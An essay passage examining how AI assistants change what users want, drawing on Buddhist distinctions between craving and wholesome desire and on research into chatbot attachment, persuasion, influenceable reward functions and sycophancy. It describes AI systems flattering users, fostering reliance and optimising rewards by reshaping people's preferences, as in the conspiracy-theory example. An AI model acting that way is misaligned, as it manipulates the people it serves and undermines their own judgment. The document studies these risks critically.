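Her calmer judgment can still have some influence. She could arrange in advance for the assistant to reply once with a sentence she wrote, and then stop if she repeats the request. She could also put the phone in a box with a timer. The box would keep her from the phone until morning, as the ropes kept Ulysses from the Sirens, but she could go on wanting it. An arrangement to keep weakening a desire while she objects is more troubling, because it might also wear away her reason for objecting.

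### Whose wish is it, if there is no self?

All of this assumes that the wish belongs to somebody, which is awkward for Buddhists. They hold that no lasting self lies behind the stream of experiences, and the Buddha rejected the question "Who craves?" If nobody owns the craving, presumably nobody owns the aspiration to be rid of it. "The user's own wish" would then refer to nothing, and the woman who consented on the first of the month could not bind the woman who exists on the ninth or authorise anything for her.

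Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, shows how far this is from Frankfurt's view. For Frankfurt, people define who they are by siding with some of their desires against others. Levine reads Buddhists as advising us to name a desire and try to set it aside without embracing or denouncing it, since it arose from natural causes. He concludes that, because Buddhists do not see us as persons, they may simply be recommending compassion rather than a second-order volition to be a compassionate person.

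The traditional reply is that Buddhists do recognise persons, as a convention. In a verse from the canon, the nun Vajirā says that people speak of "a being" when the five aggregates are present, just as they use the word "chariot" when the parts are put together. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nāgasena uses the same comparison and then explains why the convention matters. A man who steals mangoes can't escape punishment by arguing that the owner planted different mangoes from the ones he took, because the stolen fruit grew from the planted fruit. The same sort of connection makes it reasonable to hold the woman to what she said last week, or to let her take it back.

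The Buddha relied on this convention himself. When a brahmin told him that nobody acts, either for themselves or for others, he asked how a man who had walked up on his own and would walk away on his own could say that. In this everyday sense, the woman's wish is hers because it arose in her, from her own experience and reflection, much as her toothache is hers. A hospital can check that the right patient signed a consent form without proof that she has an unchanging self. Dependent arising does complicate ownership, since every wish has causes and some of hers may be conversations with the assistant. But we can still ask which causes led to her wish, as the condition of voluntariness already requires.

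A more serious objection comes from within Buddhism. The eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva argued that suffering has no owner, so we should prevent all of it simply because it is suffering. An assistant that took this to heart might reduce craving wherever it found it and regard consent as a mere courtesy, since there is no real self to give it. But Śāntideva was urging people to care about strangers as much as themselves, and it doesn't follow that one person can do another's training for them. The *Dhammapada*, a canonical collection of verses, says that purity and impurity depend on oneself and that no one can purify another. If that is right, the woman has to take part in weakening her own craving, and an assistant that bypassed her would not give her what the Buddhist path offers, even if she never picked up her phone again.

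## How AI systems change what people want, and the rules proposed for it

The woman with the phone knew about her programme and had agreed to it. Most people whose wants change after they talk to an AI system have not agreed to the change, and the company that built the system may not have intended it. Researchers have begun to measure such changes in randomised experiments and to propose rules for them.

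### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to friendliness, then adding or subtracting different amounts of it. The warmest version joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the coldest gave only formal answers.

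In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session that gap had shrunk to 4 points, but the gap in attachment had grown. Over the month, people with the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. By the end they were also 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for how keen they had been at the start. The warmer versions did not make them measurably less lonely or depressed. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once, and a month later the warmth of their version made no detectable difference to how much AI companionship they wanted.

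Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, a distinction Buddhists would recognise. The reader who checked the phone again with no light to prompt it had moved from craving to clinging. The 23 per cent of participants who wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less had perhaps done the same. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one leads one more person in every 23 to follow this pattern, or one more in every 11 if they also talk about their feelings instead of politics.

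These effects are modest, and the researchers measured what people said they intended to do, not what they did afterwards. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without craving it.

But the result is awkward for the aspiration rule, because a developer can produce it without trying to change anyone's desires. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and warm models do best in those. A company that was only trying to please its users could follow the rule as written and still leave them wanting more of its product.

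### Advice about a stranger's dilemma

A system can also shift people's priorities even when its designers have told it to stay neutral. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice to strangers with real problems, such as an 18-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer but whose stepfather wanted him to study law. Each participant advised on three different problems and, after each one, read short descriptions of people with various values and rated how much each person resembled them. In the second round, 150 participants discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The chatbots had instructions to help them think and never to recommend anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

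On a scale from 1 to 6, those who had a conversation moved towards personal ambition and independence, relative to duty and concern for others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who only read. This was between about a third and a half of a standard deviation. Most of the shift came from valuing personal success more, and people cared about others almost as much as before. The difference had disappeared by the third round, which involved no AI. People's opinions of the model didn't predict how far they shifted.

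The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain some of the effect. The conversations probably made people think more about ambitions they already had, rather than giving them new ones, and the effect faded once they had another problem to think about. But even a temporary change could affect a lasting decision, such as whether to take a job in another city. Deliberate influence may also last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks.

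### New desires and new beliefs

People can start to pursue something different without a change in what they ultimately want. Someone who reads an article saying that walking is good for the heart, and starts walking to work, may have wanted a healthy heart all along. If the article turned out to be wrong, they would presumably go back to taking the bus. But if they had come to enjoy the walk, they would keep walking, and we could say they had acquired a new desire.

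Many experiments on persuasion can't separate a change in what people believe from a change in what they care about. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a design in which people rate their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. A woman whose rating of a new tax rises from 40 to 55 may have learned something about the tax or come to care more about equality. The researchers also asked participants to write down why their attitude had shifted, which helps, though people aren't always right about their own reasons.

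Kirk and colleagues measured beliefs and desires separately. After a month, people with the warmer versions of the chatbot were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. That belief could explain some of their desire for AI companionship, since most people prefer the company of a conscious being. But the belief grew steadily with the chatbot's warmth, while the desire was strongest among people with a moderately warm version and weaker among those with the warmest. So the desire probably wasn't just a consequence of the belief.

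The aspiration rule refers only to desires, so an assistant could get round it by changing a person's beliefs. Suppose an assistant wants to reduce a man's interest in restaurants and tells him that his favourite one failed a hygiene inspection. If this is false, the assistant has lied, which is wrong regardless of the rule. If it is true, he would probably want to know. The case is harder if the assistant mentions every failed inspection and never a good meal. Each statement is accurate, but together they reduce his interest in restaurants. For the rule to work, "try to change" has to cover the choice of which truths to mention.

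### When the system can change the standard

Computer scientists usually treat what a person wants as fixed. In their standard model, a Markov decision process, a system chooses actions that move the world from one state to another, and a reward function gives each step a score. Training looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the first general formal account of what goes wrong when an AI system's actions also change what a person wants. In their model, a person can be in different cognitive states, each written θ, and each state has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another, and the same action may score well by one state's reward function and badly by another's. They call a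 situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have.

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at minus 100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at plus 100. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, scored by what he wants at each step, will show him the first theory because the later gains outweigh the initial loss by the third step.

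Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's original self clearly seems the better judge because the story is about conspiracy theories. If we replace them with physiotherapy, which Bob dreads until he has tried it, the mathematics stays exactly the same, but his later self seems wiser and the influence seems welcome.

### Ten days of scrolling or walking

Suppose an accountant has a free hour every evening and spends it either scrolling on his phone or walking. At present, scrolling is worth 5 a day to him and walking is worth 2. His assistant could turn him into someone for whom scrolling is worth 1 and walking 4. The totals over ten days are:

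| | Ten days of scrolling | Ten days of walking |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored by his craving self** | 50 | 20 |
| **Scored by his changed self** | 10 | 40 |

Each self prefers its own way of life by 30 points, so neither can judge neutrally between them. Adding the two selves' scores doesn't help, because each way of life totals 60. A compromise doesn't help either, because each evening he walks instead of scrolling lowers the craving self's score by 3 points and raises the changed self's by 3.

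Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a system might use. Suppose that the accountant starts with his craving preferences and would keep them if the assistant left him alone. The standards then give these results:

| Whose scores count | Result for the accountant |
|---|---|
| Each day's self on that day (real-time reward) | Scroll: 50 beats 40 |
| The self he ends up as (final reward) | Scroll: 50 beats 40 |
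| The self he starts as (initial reward) | Scroll: 50 beats 20 |
| The selves he would have had without the assistant (natural shifts reward) | Scroll: 50 beats 20 |
| Each day's self, with no influence on his preferences allowed (constrained real-time reward) | Scroll: 50 beats 20 |
| Today's self, looking no further than today (myopic reward) | Scroll: 5 beats 2 |
| One self that the designer treats as correct (privileged reward) | Depends on the designer |
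| Every possible self, none of which may do worse than if the assistant did nothing (ParetoUD) | Scroll: any walking costs the craving self points |

Under seven of the eight standards, the assistant leaves him on his phone. The first two give that result only because the craving self's scores happen to be larger. If we double the changed self's scores, to 2 for scrolling and 8 for walking, his choices would stay the same. But under the first two standards the assistant should then change him, because 80 is more than 50. It is hard to see how anyone could find out whether a good evening is worth as much to one self as to the other.

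With the original numbers, the same two standards would also let the assistant turn a contented walker into a scroller, because 50 is higher than 40. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems which recommend videos or posts already optimise something close to the first standard, but use clicks instead of satisfaction. They conclude that each of the eight standards either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

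### What an aspiration adds

So far the accountant has had no opinion about which self to be. Suppose he tells his assistant that he would like to become someone who looks forward to a walk. This wish gives him a third standard, by which he can rank the two selves rather than two ways of spending an hour. It differs from his craving self's judgment of the evening, because he would still score tonight's scrolling at 5, and from his changed self's judgment, because that self doesn't exist yet. The table of scores doesn't capture this wish, since another accountant could have the same scores without it.

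Of the eight standards, privileged reward comes closest to this, except that here the user, not the designer, picks the favoured self. Giving a system the aspiration as a score to maximise would still be a mistake. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet becomes one and hates it. A system that maximised reward as judged by his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he was.

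An aspiration works better as a permission that the person can limit or withdraw. The accountant may want scrolling and walking to appeal to him equally, at 3 each, so that he can choose between them each evening. An assistant acting within that permission would stop once the two were equal, whereas one maximising his enjoyment of walking would keep increasing it.

This standard isn't neutral, since the wish may itself be a craving. The standard also can't show that walking is the better life. But unlike either row of scores, it gives the accountant a say in who he becomes, provided that the assistant didn't plant the wish.

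### Five conditions on acceptable change

Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD, the last of the eight standards, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. They think people's preferences always form partly through interaction with the world, so influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. In their view, designers should decide which kinds of influence to allow.

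The model divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The accountant might want to scroll tonight, aim to lose weight, think of himself as an outdoor person and value his health. The model keeps his beliefs separate from all four layers. It also separates what the AI does from how its designers arranged the interaction, so that the designers can't blame the AI for a badly designed menu.

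Kanwal and Tran then propose five conditions for acceptable change. The first, inner coherence, limits how much the layers may conflict. The accountant's layers conflict every evening. His assistant could reduce the conflict by helping him walk or by convincing him that he was never an outdoor person. Kanwal and Tran would clearly prefer that it help him walk, since they write about revising goals to support deeper commitments, but their formula measures only how much the layers disagree.

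The second condition, reflective endorsement, is that the person should not wish, at the end, that things had gone differently. This has the same weakness as the vampires' testimony, because the change itself may produce the approval. For example, if an assistant turned a walker into a happy scroller, the change would meet this condition.

The third condition, bounded influence, addresses part of that problem by limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline. The baseline might be how those preferences would have developed with minimal intervention or, in education, with a human tutor. By the simplest distance measure Kanwal and Tran suggest, the accountant's preferences move by 6 in total, because scrolling falls by 4 and walking rises by 2. Spread evenly over ten days, that is 0.6 a day, so a daily limit of 0.5 would slow the change.

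They also set a limit on cumulative influence, calculated by adding up the person's distance from the baseline at every step. The accountant's total would be 33 after ten days. It would then rise by 6 every day they kept counting, even if the assistant did nothing more. A lasting change therefore counts more toward the limit than one that wears off, which seems backwards if the accountant asked for the change.

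The fourth condition, epistemic integrity, is that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that preferences depend on. This rules out lying about restaurant hygiene. It might also rule out the selective truths, if they left the man with a false impression of restaurants in general. The fifth, empowerment under uncertainty, is that the less sure a system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

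None of Kanwal and Tran's five "meta-preferences" depends on whether the person asked to change. The term suggests the user's own wishes about their wishes, but in practice somebody else would have to choose the conditions and set the limits. Kanwal and Tran say that theirs are only one possible set. They also accept that leaving people alone is an inadequate baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that intervention may then be necessary to preserve a person's agency. This conflicts with the aspiration rule, under which an assistant would have to leave Frankfurt's contented addict alone. In the accountant's case the two approaches could work together, since a man who has asked to change may still want a limit on how fast he changes.

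### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to representing what people care about as bare preferences or scores. The accountant's score of 5 for scrolling could mean that he loves it, that his friends expect him to keep up, or that he can't stop. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which include an account of what counts as a value, so that a system can distinguish love or responsibility from an addiction or a passing fad.

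In one such model, values are what people attend to when they make a meaningful choice, unless it is merely a means to something else. If the assistant asks the accountant why he wants to walk, he may say that it burns calories. If it asks what a good walk is like, he may say that he notices the trees and stops arguing with his boss in his head. The assistant would then have reason to suggest sitting in the park on some evenings, even though this adds nothing to his step count.

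Edelman and colleagues report that Klingefjord and colleagues have tried this method on a representative sample of Americans. A language model interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some first answered "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and then talked about giving her a chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser. Afterwards, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

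This resembles the distinction between chanda and taṇhā, but without the Buddhist goal. It also handles the case of Payutto's janitor quite well. If he wants his salary to feed his children, the model would record his love for them and leave out the money.

One answer Edelman and colleagues draw from philosophers is that a change in values is an improvement when the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. This is more demanding than later approval, because the changed accountant would have to explain what he had been missing. But Bob will also say that he had been missing something until he discovered the conspiracy theories. Someone would have to check his facts before rejecting his explanation, so a thick model also needs something like Kanwal and Tran's fourth condition.

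Kanwal and Tran complain that full-stack alignment describes how values should fit together but offers no mechanism for making them fit. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". Even a good thick model would show an assistant only what the accountant values, not whether he wants its help.

### What the developers have written

AI companies mostly state their rules in ordinary language. Edelman and colleagues criticize this approach, which they call "values-as-text". For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the AI should provide them, refuse or explain the ideas.

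In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) set out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), presents the document's "thorough explanation of our intentions" as an important feature. That partly answers the criticism, since explaining the reason for a rule gives a model more guidance in new cases. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people, try to increase their engagement or reliance, or influence them by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. When people rely on Claude, it should consider whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who just needs a working program may be happy never to learn to code, but a programming student probably wouldn't be.

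OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise forbids its models to steer users to pursue their own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. In October 2025 the company added a section on users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this concern is sensible.

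What people would endorse on reflection is a different standard from what they aspire to. The accountant might never have mentioned his evenings, but might still agree on reflection that he would be better off walking. An assistant that acted on this hypothetical agreement would be acting on its own guess, which it could make about almost anyone with a bad habit. Askell and colleagues mainly use the standard to keep Claude from encouraging unhealthy reliance, where a wrong guess does less damage. Hypothetical agreement would be much weaker permission to change someone's desires than an actual request.

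The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to "mainline, general-access Claude models", and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built to coach people out of their habits might be one of these, though a rule about changing desires would matter more for it than for most models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

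### Changing the model instead of the user

Some researchers have proposed building Buddhist qualities into the AI itself, which is different from using AI to make its users less driven by craving. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025), a version of the *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* paper, recommends four. Mindfulness would help a model notice and correct goals that form while it works. Emptiness, the Buddhist idea that nothing has a fixed essence, would keep it from holding any goal too rigidly. Non-duality would soften the boundary it draws between itself and others, and boundless care would make it concerned for the flourishing of every being.

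In tests, prompts based on these principles improved the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on AILuminate, a benchmark for AI safety. The benchmark scores the model's answers and doesn't measure whether they reduce users' craving, which could persist even after a year of talking to a perfectly mindful assistant.

The model's character would still affect how it treats people who want to change, and not always for the better. If the assistant held its goals lightly, it would presumably be more willing to drop the accountant's walking programme when he got tired of it. Non-duality seems riskier, because consent depends on a boundary between the assistant's aims and the user's. Without that boundary, the assistant might treat the accountant's scrolling as its own bad habit and see no need to ask his permission before trying to break it.

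## Whether people or machines can tell the two desires apart

An assistant that respected the boundary between its own aims and the accountant's would ask him before trying to change what he wants. If it also had to make sure that his wish was wholesome, it would need a way to judge his answer. No validated measure appears to separate chanda from taṇhā, but psychologists have measured several things that resemble one or the other, and some of those measures might capture part of the difference.

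Nearly all ways of telling the two desires apart rely on people reporting their own motives, which people do less well than they think. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. They sincerely gave a plausible cause because they had no access to the real one. The woman with the phone may be doing the same when she explains why she wants to put it down.

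### Questionnaires based on Buddhist teaching

At least one questionnaire produces a score for chanda. In *A Mixed Methods Study on Learning Behaviors Based on the Four Principles*, Trirungruang, Abhichando and Kaewsri gave 64 questions about the four bases of success to 376 students at a Buddhist university in Thailand. Chanda had the highest average of the four, 4.24, presumably out of 5. In a pilot with 30 people, the whole questionnaire had a Cronbach's alpha of .92. Alpha usually runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. A high alpha shows that the answers are consistent, but the items could still measure the wrong thing. The questionnaire treats chanda as satisfaction with one's studies and has no score for craving, so a student who loves studying because he loves coming top would probably still score high on chanda.

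Other researchers have measured how far people keep the five precepts, the basic Buddhist rules against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and intoxicants. *Death anxiety as mediator* describes a "Desire Questionnaire" with one subscale for each precept. It measures what people have given up but not why, and someone can give up alcohol to look holy. The Precept Practice Questionnaire, used in *The Mediating Role of Precepts and Meditation on Attachment and Depressive Symptoms*, comes closer to Payutto's distinction because it includes an item on why people keep the precepts. They can answer that it is good for everyone, that they want others to see them as a good person, or that they have no idea. But this is a single optional item, and most people can tell which answer sounds best.

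The most thoroughly tested scale in this area is the Nonattachment Scale, which Baljinder Sahdra, Phillip Shaver and Kirk Brown published in 2010. Nine experts from three Buddhist traditions rated 135 candidate statements, and the final version has 30. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 6. One statement, quoted in *The Toronto Mindfulness Scale and the State Mindfulness Scale*, is "I can let go of regrets and feelings of dissatisfaction about the past".

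The scale has also worked well in other countries. *The Relationship Between Non-Attachment And Mental Health Among Vietnamese Buddhists* reports an alpha of .93, the same as in the original samples, and finds that people who score higher tend to be somewhat less depressed (a correlation of −.34). Feliu-Soler, Soler and colleagues tested the Spanish version on 335 meditators and 270 non-meditators (*Psychometric Properties of the Spanish Version of the Nonattachment Scale*, 2016). Short forms are less consistent, partly because alpha tends to fall when there are fewer items. The Turkish short form had an alpha of .77 among 244 adults (*Psychometric Properties of Turkish Versions of the Non-Attachment Scale Short Form*, 2024).

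Even if the scale is reliable, it measures a person's general tendency to cling, whereas applying the aspiration rule requires judging a particular wish. Someone who is generally relaxed about life can still crave one thing, and Ānanda's monk, who longed for what another monk had, might have scored badly on the day his wish did him the most good. The scale also measures only the absence of clinging, so a man who no longer cares about anything might truthfully agree that he can let go of his regrets without having any chanda.

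*Letting Go of Self* (Whitehead, Bates and colleagues, 2018) introduced a related scale for nonattachment to self, meaning a lack of fixation on thoughts and feelings about oneself. This is the nearest anyone has come to measuring Payutto's third contrast, the involvement of a sense of self. But the scale still rates the whole person rather than a particular desire, and it relies on people to admit they are fixated on their self-image.

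### Harmonious and obsessive passion

The psychologist Robert Vallerand has spent more than twenty years studying a distinction that sounds a lot like Payutto's. Vallerand and Robichaud (2024) define a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that people love, value, spend a lot of time on and see as part of who they are. People with a harmonious passion do the activity freely, and it fits with the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel pressure to do it, often because their self-worth or other people's approval depends on it, and it conflicts with other things they care about. Payutto's two medical students would fit this scheme.

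The two kinds of passion also go with different experiences. In three studies, each with between 251 and 526 people, Vallerand and Robichaud found that harmonious passion was linked to higher wellbeing through positive emotions, and obsessive passion to lower wellbeing through negative ones. *The psychology of passion* had earlier pooled 94 studies of the two passions. The scale is also reliable. In *Work demands, self-care, and mental health in lawyers*, lawyers rated statements such as "I have difficulties controlling my urge to do my work", and alpha was .89 for the harmonious items and .93 for the obsessive ones. Among Chinese pickleball players, in *Associations of harmonious and obsessive passion with attitudes toward playing through pain*, the figures were .87 and .89. The two-part structure fits some samples less well, and the fit was rather weak for the 400 young players in *The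 role of passion and affect in adolescents’ basketball participation*.

Moeller, Keiner and Grassinger (2015), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, studied 1,149 adolescents and young adults in Germany and Brazil and found that most were either high in both harmonious and obsessive passion or low in both. They found no mainly obsessive group in any of their four samples. Earlier researchers had classified people by how they ranked against others on each scale, but Moeller and colleagues used people's actual answers. The two methods can give different results because most people agree more with the harmonious items than with the obsessive ones. A woman who mostly agrees that her running fits in with her life, and is lukewarm about whether she has an uncontrollable urge to run, may rank below average on the harmonious scale and above average on the obsessive one, so the earlier method would classify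 her as obsessive.

If chanda and taṇhā are as mixed as the two passions, a classifier that must assign each user to one or the other will make the same mistake as the ranking method, and its results will look certain. In a 2025 review, *Specific, situated, intra-individual, ambivalent, and open*, Moeller adds that researchers still haven't settled how to model passion. Because so few studies have followed people over time, nobody knows whether a harmonious passion can turn into an obsessive one, though Payutto is sure that chanda can turn into taṇhā.

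The passion scale also covers only activities people love, so it doesn't measure the desire for a drink or the desire to stop wanting one. And a passion can be in harmony with the rest of someone's life without being good. A burglar who loves picking locks might have a harmonious passion if it doesn't conflict with his work or family life.

### Desires during an ordinary week

Experience sampling records people's desires close to when they have them, whereas questionnaires rely on people's general descriptions of themselves. In a recent example, *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, participants carried a study phone that sounded eight times a day for a week. Each time, they reported whether they had felt a desire in the past hour, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted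 on it.

For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave beepers to 205 adults and collected 7,827 reports of desire. Citing that research, *Self-control in daily life* reports that people try to resist about 42 per cent of temptations. According to *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, the strongest desires were for sleep and sex. Desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, although both are supposed to be addictive. So the strength of a desire is probably a poor guide to how much hold it has on someone, and an assistant shouldn't assume that a mildly worded request comes from a mild craving.

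A larger and later study, *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, collected 41,461 reports and found a conflict in about a third of them. Resisting temptation was the least common kind of conflict, at 7 per cent of all reports, while trouble getting started on something, usually studying, appeared in almost 18 per cent. This is consistent with Payutto's view that craving stops people acting more often than it makes them act.

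However, these researchers measure conflict between desires and goals, which isn't the same as craving. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, 2026) describes the current view that a desire becomes a self-control problem only when it conflicts with a person's goals. On that view, Frankfurt's contented addict has no problem to report. The result is even stranger for the woman who wants to lose her appetite so that people will admire her figure. Because her goal is to be thin, the method would record her ordinary hunger as the temptation and her craving for admiration as the goal that hunger threatens.

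*The Qwantify app dataset* comes from a sampling study that draws a more promising contrast, between desires to benefit oneself regardless of others and desires to improve someone else's wellbeing. The paper notes that Buddhist philosophers make a similar distinction. This contrast would identify much of what Payutto means by lovingkindness, but his chanda also includes wanting one's own body to be healthy, and a reformer's desire to improve other people can be craving.

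### Wanting without liking

Brain studies might help tell the two desires apart where self-report can't. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, have argued since the late 1980s that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine-producing cells in the relevant part of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside a full dish, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar water in their mouths. Apparently they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

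In a later experiment, rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of unbearably salty water, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting. So an animal can want something it has never liked. Something similar seems to happen to a minority of people with Parkinson's disease, who start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and lose the urge when the dose comes down.

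This is good evidence for the Buddhist claim that craving and pleasure can occur separately. The Buddha, who was said to taste his food without passion for the taste, would be an example of liking with very little wanting. The people who grew keener on a warm chatbot as they enjoyed it less would be an example of the reverse. But Berridge and Robinson distinguish this cue-driven pull from ordinary wanting, which involves a goal and some belief about how to reach it. Ordinary wanting can be just as unwholesome. Someone patiently planning revenge might show no unusual cue-driven pull. Dopamine presumably also helps a nurse look forward to a shift she finds worthwhile. A gap between wanting and liking is therefore a fair warning sign of craving for pleasure, but a less useful sign of craving to be somebody, and an assistant can't measure it from what a user types.

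Western psychologists use the word "craving" more narrowly than Buddhists do. According to *Reliability and validity of an equanimity questionnaire*, psychologists mostly mean intense desires that lead to addictive behaviour, while Buddhists also include striving for a promotion or being unable to stop thinking about someone. Even an excellent scale for the urge to smoke could therefore miss most of taṇhā.

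### What a language model can read from a message

Language models have become very good at one version of this problem. Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests of emotional intelligence designed for people. The tests asked what someone in a described situation would feel or how they should handle it. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and today's models are far more capable.

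Motives seemed harder for language models to identify. *MotiveBench* (2025) has 600 questions about why people act as they do in 200 written scenarios, and even the best models tested fell short of human reasoning. They had particular trouble with love and belonging, and tended to see people as more rational and idealistic than they are. Newer models may well have closed the gap, but any that still idealize people will tend to mistake craving for wholesome desire.

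Higher scores on such tests would be limited evidence that people or machines can tell the two desires apart, because whoever wrote each scenario also decided the right answer and included clues to it. The man with the watches gives his assistant only one sentence, at midnight, about being sick of wanting things. Even a clever reader couldn't tell from that sentence whether he hates the wanting or hates himself. He may not know either, and the answer may depend on what happens next week.

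Models also tend to accept people's descriptions of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng's team presented models with both sides of the same moral conflict, and in 48 per cent of cases the models told whichever side was asking that it was right.

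A model that tends to agree with users would be a bad judge of their aspirations. If a user writes "I've thought about it carefully and this comes from a good place", the model may accept that. Developers could test for this by giving a model the same facts twice, once with that sentence and once without, and seeing how often the verdict changes. Training can reduce the tendency, but companies have an ongoing reason not to try too hard, because users prefer flattery.

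### How asking changes the answer

The assistant could ask the accountant what he wants instead of guessing, but Kanwal and Tran review decades of research suggesting that his answer will depend partly on how it asks. People express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them, or put a price on them. The accountant might choose walking over scrolling, rate tonight's scrolling as more enjoyable, and offer to pay nothing for help with either. Question order also matters, so he will probably say yes more enthusiastically to changing his evenings if the assistant first asks how he slept than if it first asks about his friends' messages. Hunger, tiredness and arousal shift people's answers as well, so it also matters what time of day the assistant asks.

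Answering questions about one's desires can also change them. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference before. So a user who idly types that he wants to be free of his phone may want it more as a result. Psychologists have also temporarily increased harmonious or obsessive passion with a writing exercise. Kanwal and Tran call elicitation "itself an intervention", which complicates a rule that lets a system intervene only where the aspiration already exists, because asking about the aspiration may help create it.

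If an assistant helps people who say "I aspire to be less attached to food" and turns away people who say "I want to be thinner than my sister", the second group will soon learn to use the first group's wording. Few of them need be lying. University applicants learn to describe their ambitions as a wish to serve others, and many come to half believe it. An assistant that explains its refusals speeds this up by showing users what to write next time. The wording then becomes worthless as evidence of which desire a person has, soonest among those who most want the change.

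### A worked example with invented numbers

The following figures are invented to show how errors add up. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to help them change a desire. Of these requests, 600 are mainly wholesome and 400 are mainly driven by craving. A classifier labels 80 per cent of each kind correctly.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly wholesome** | 480 | 120 | 600 |
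| **Mainly craving** | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| **Total** | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Of the 560 requests accepted, 80 (14 per cent) come from craving. Of the 440 refused as craving, 120 (27 per cent) come from wholesome desire.

These shares depend on who is asking. If the assistant belonged to a dieting app and only 200 of the 1,000 requests were wholesome, the same classifier would accept 160 wholesome requests and 160 craving-driven ones, so half of the requests it accepted would come from craving. The results also get worse as people learn how to phrase their requests. If half of the 320 people the classifier rightly refused in the original example rephrased their requests and got through, it would have accepted 720 requests in total, a third of them from craving.

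A deeper problem is that nobody could fill in the table. To say that a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, someone must already know the correct label for each request, and if motives are as mixed as Payutto thinks, many requests have no correct label. Labelling a request "mainly" one desire or the other hides this problem without solving it. Judges would also use different standards, and could easily disagree about the patient who takes his medicine in a panic.

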